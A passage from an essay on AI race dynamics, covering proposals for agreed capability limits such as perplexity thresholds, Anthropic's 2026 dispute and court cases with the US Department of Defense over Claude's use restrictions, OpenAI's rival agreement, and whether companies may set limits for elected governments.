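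OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI has since called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

A company that publicly describes the danger can't later claim ignorance, and waiting for an agreement doesn't excuse it from doing what it can alone. OpenAI showed that some restraint is possible when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals kept working.

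### A limit that rivals could agree on

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

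An agreed limit needs a measurement that rivals can check. OpenAI, through Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the next word is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the labs could agree not to go below a certain figure until they had stronger safeguards.

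Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. A lab might then respect the limit while training its agents to be much better hackers.

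Kaplan's objection is serious if the payoff for carelessness is 5, because companies would then have a reason to exploit any gap in the measurement. Outside inspectors could test dangerous abilities directly, though they would need access to models before release. Labs that never joined the agreement could ignore it. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break American antitrust law unless the government gives them permission, so even willing companies may need legislation.

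### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Sometimes the customer rejects the limits. In 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over two restrictions on its model Claude.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another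 supplier.

The department held that the military should decide how to use its tools, within the law. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

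Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's risk assessment, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

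The district court found that once the department had deployed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down, or see what staff asked it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and could rely only on the contract. Relying on a contract is a weak form of oversight, but it also gives little reason to fear sabotage.

### What the rivals did

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three things it will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Yet the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract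 refers to those laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes would not loosen it.

OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, and involves staff with security clearance in the work. OpenAI says this lets it verify that nobody crosses its limits. If the Pentagon mainly worried that a supplier could interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's, since OpenAI kept more control over the running system.

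After a public backlash described by Notebookcheck, OpenAI and the department added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance, including through purchased personal data. OpenAI asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

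Michael told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work away from Anthropic by September. He said military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster.

The prediction that someone else would step in was therefore correct, but the refusal may still have made a difference. The added ban on surveillance may be the kind of side effect Glover had in mind, although OpenAI might have obtained it without the refusal. Nobody outside the department can easily tell whether the replacements do things that Anthropic would have forbidden.

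### The court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company brought two cases, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won, 2–1 |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Any manipulation that could deny a product's function, whatever the motive |
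| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

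The appeals court had signalled its view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court contrasted a contained financial risk to one company with the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. In September the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. It answered the point about remote access by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever.

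That reasoning would apply to any developer, since all developers shape their models in training. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not restrictions that a contractor states openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation upheld in September stands until a court rules otherwise.

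### Whether a company may set limits for an elected government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the same case more calmly. It argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier that can withhold critical technology is dangerous even if it means no harm. A company with worse values could use the same freedom to obstruct a justified mission.

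But a company that refuses to sell something has no veto if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. The American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids doctors to take part in executions, even where they are legal. An elected government can still decide whether to have the death penalty, but its election doesn't entitle it to every doctor's help. Elke Schwarz also points out in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026) that a legal act isn't necessarily right.

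A company's limits are easier to defend if it states them before anyone signs, because the government can then reject them and find another supplier. A right to approve exceptions during an operation is much harder to defend, because a commander may have no time to call the company. Michael says that Anthropic proposed such calls in December 2025 to allow exceptions to its bans. Secretly weakening a model, or switching it off while soldiers depend on it, would betray them and could get them killed.

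Anthropic's two restrictions also have different justifications. The one on autonomous weapons rested mainly on a claim about reliability, which a developer that has tested its model is well placed to make. An aircraft maker may likewise refuse to approve flights in conditions its aircraft can't handle. The department could check the claim by asking for the evidence and running its own tests.

The ban on mass surveillance was more of a moral and political judgment, on which Anthropic has no special expertise. If the law has fallen behind the technology, Congress should update it. Until then, Anthropic may still decline to help. Winning an election gives a government a weaker argument against that refusal than it would in other cases, because officials could use surveillance against the people trying to vote them out.

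A company's freedom to refuse shrinks as its power grows. If one developer had the only system able to stop an attack, its refusal would come close to a veto, and the government would have a strong case for compelling it under a law that courts could review. The government can avoid most of that conflict by keeping several suppliers, and Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had relied on a single model.

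A government can also make the competition excuse more plausible by punishing careful suppliers. In the two-company game where carelessness yields 3, mutual care is stable because it yields 4. If the government imposed a penalty of more than 1 on any company that insisted on safeguards, each company would do better by dropping them, even if it were certain its rival would keep them.
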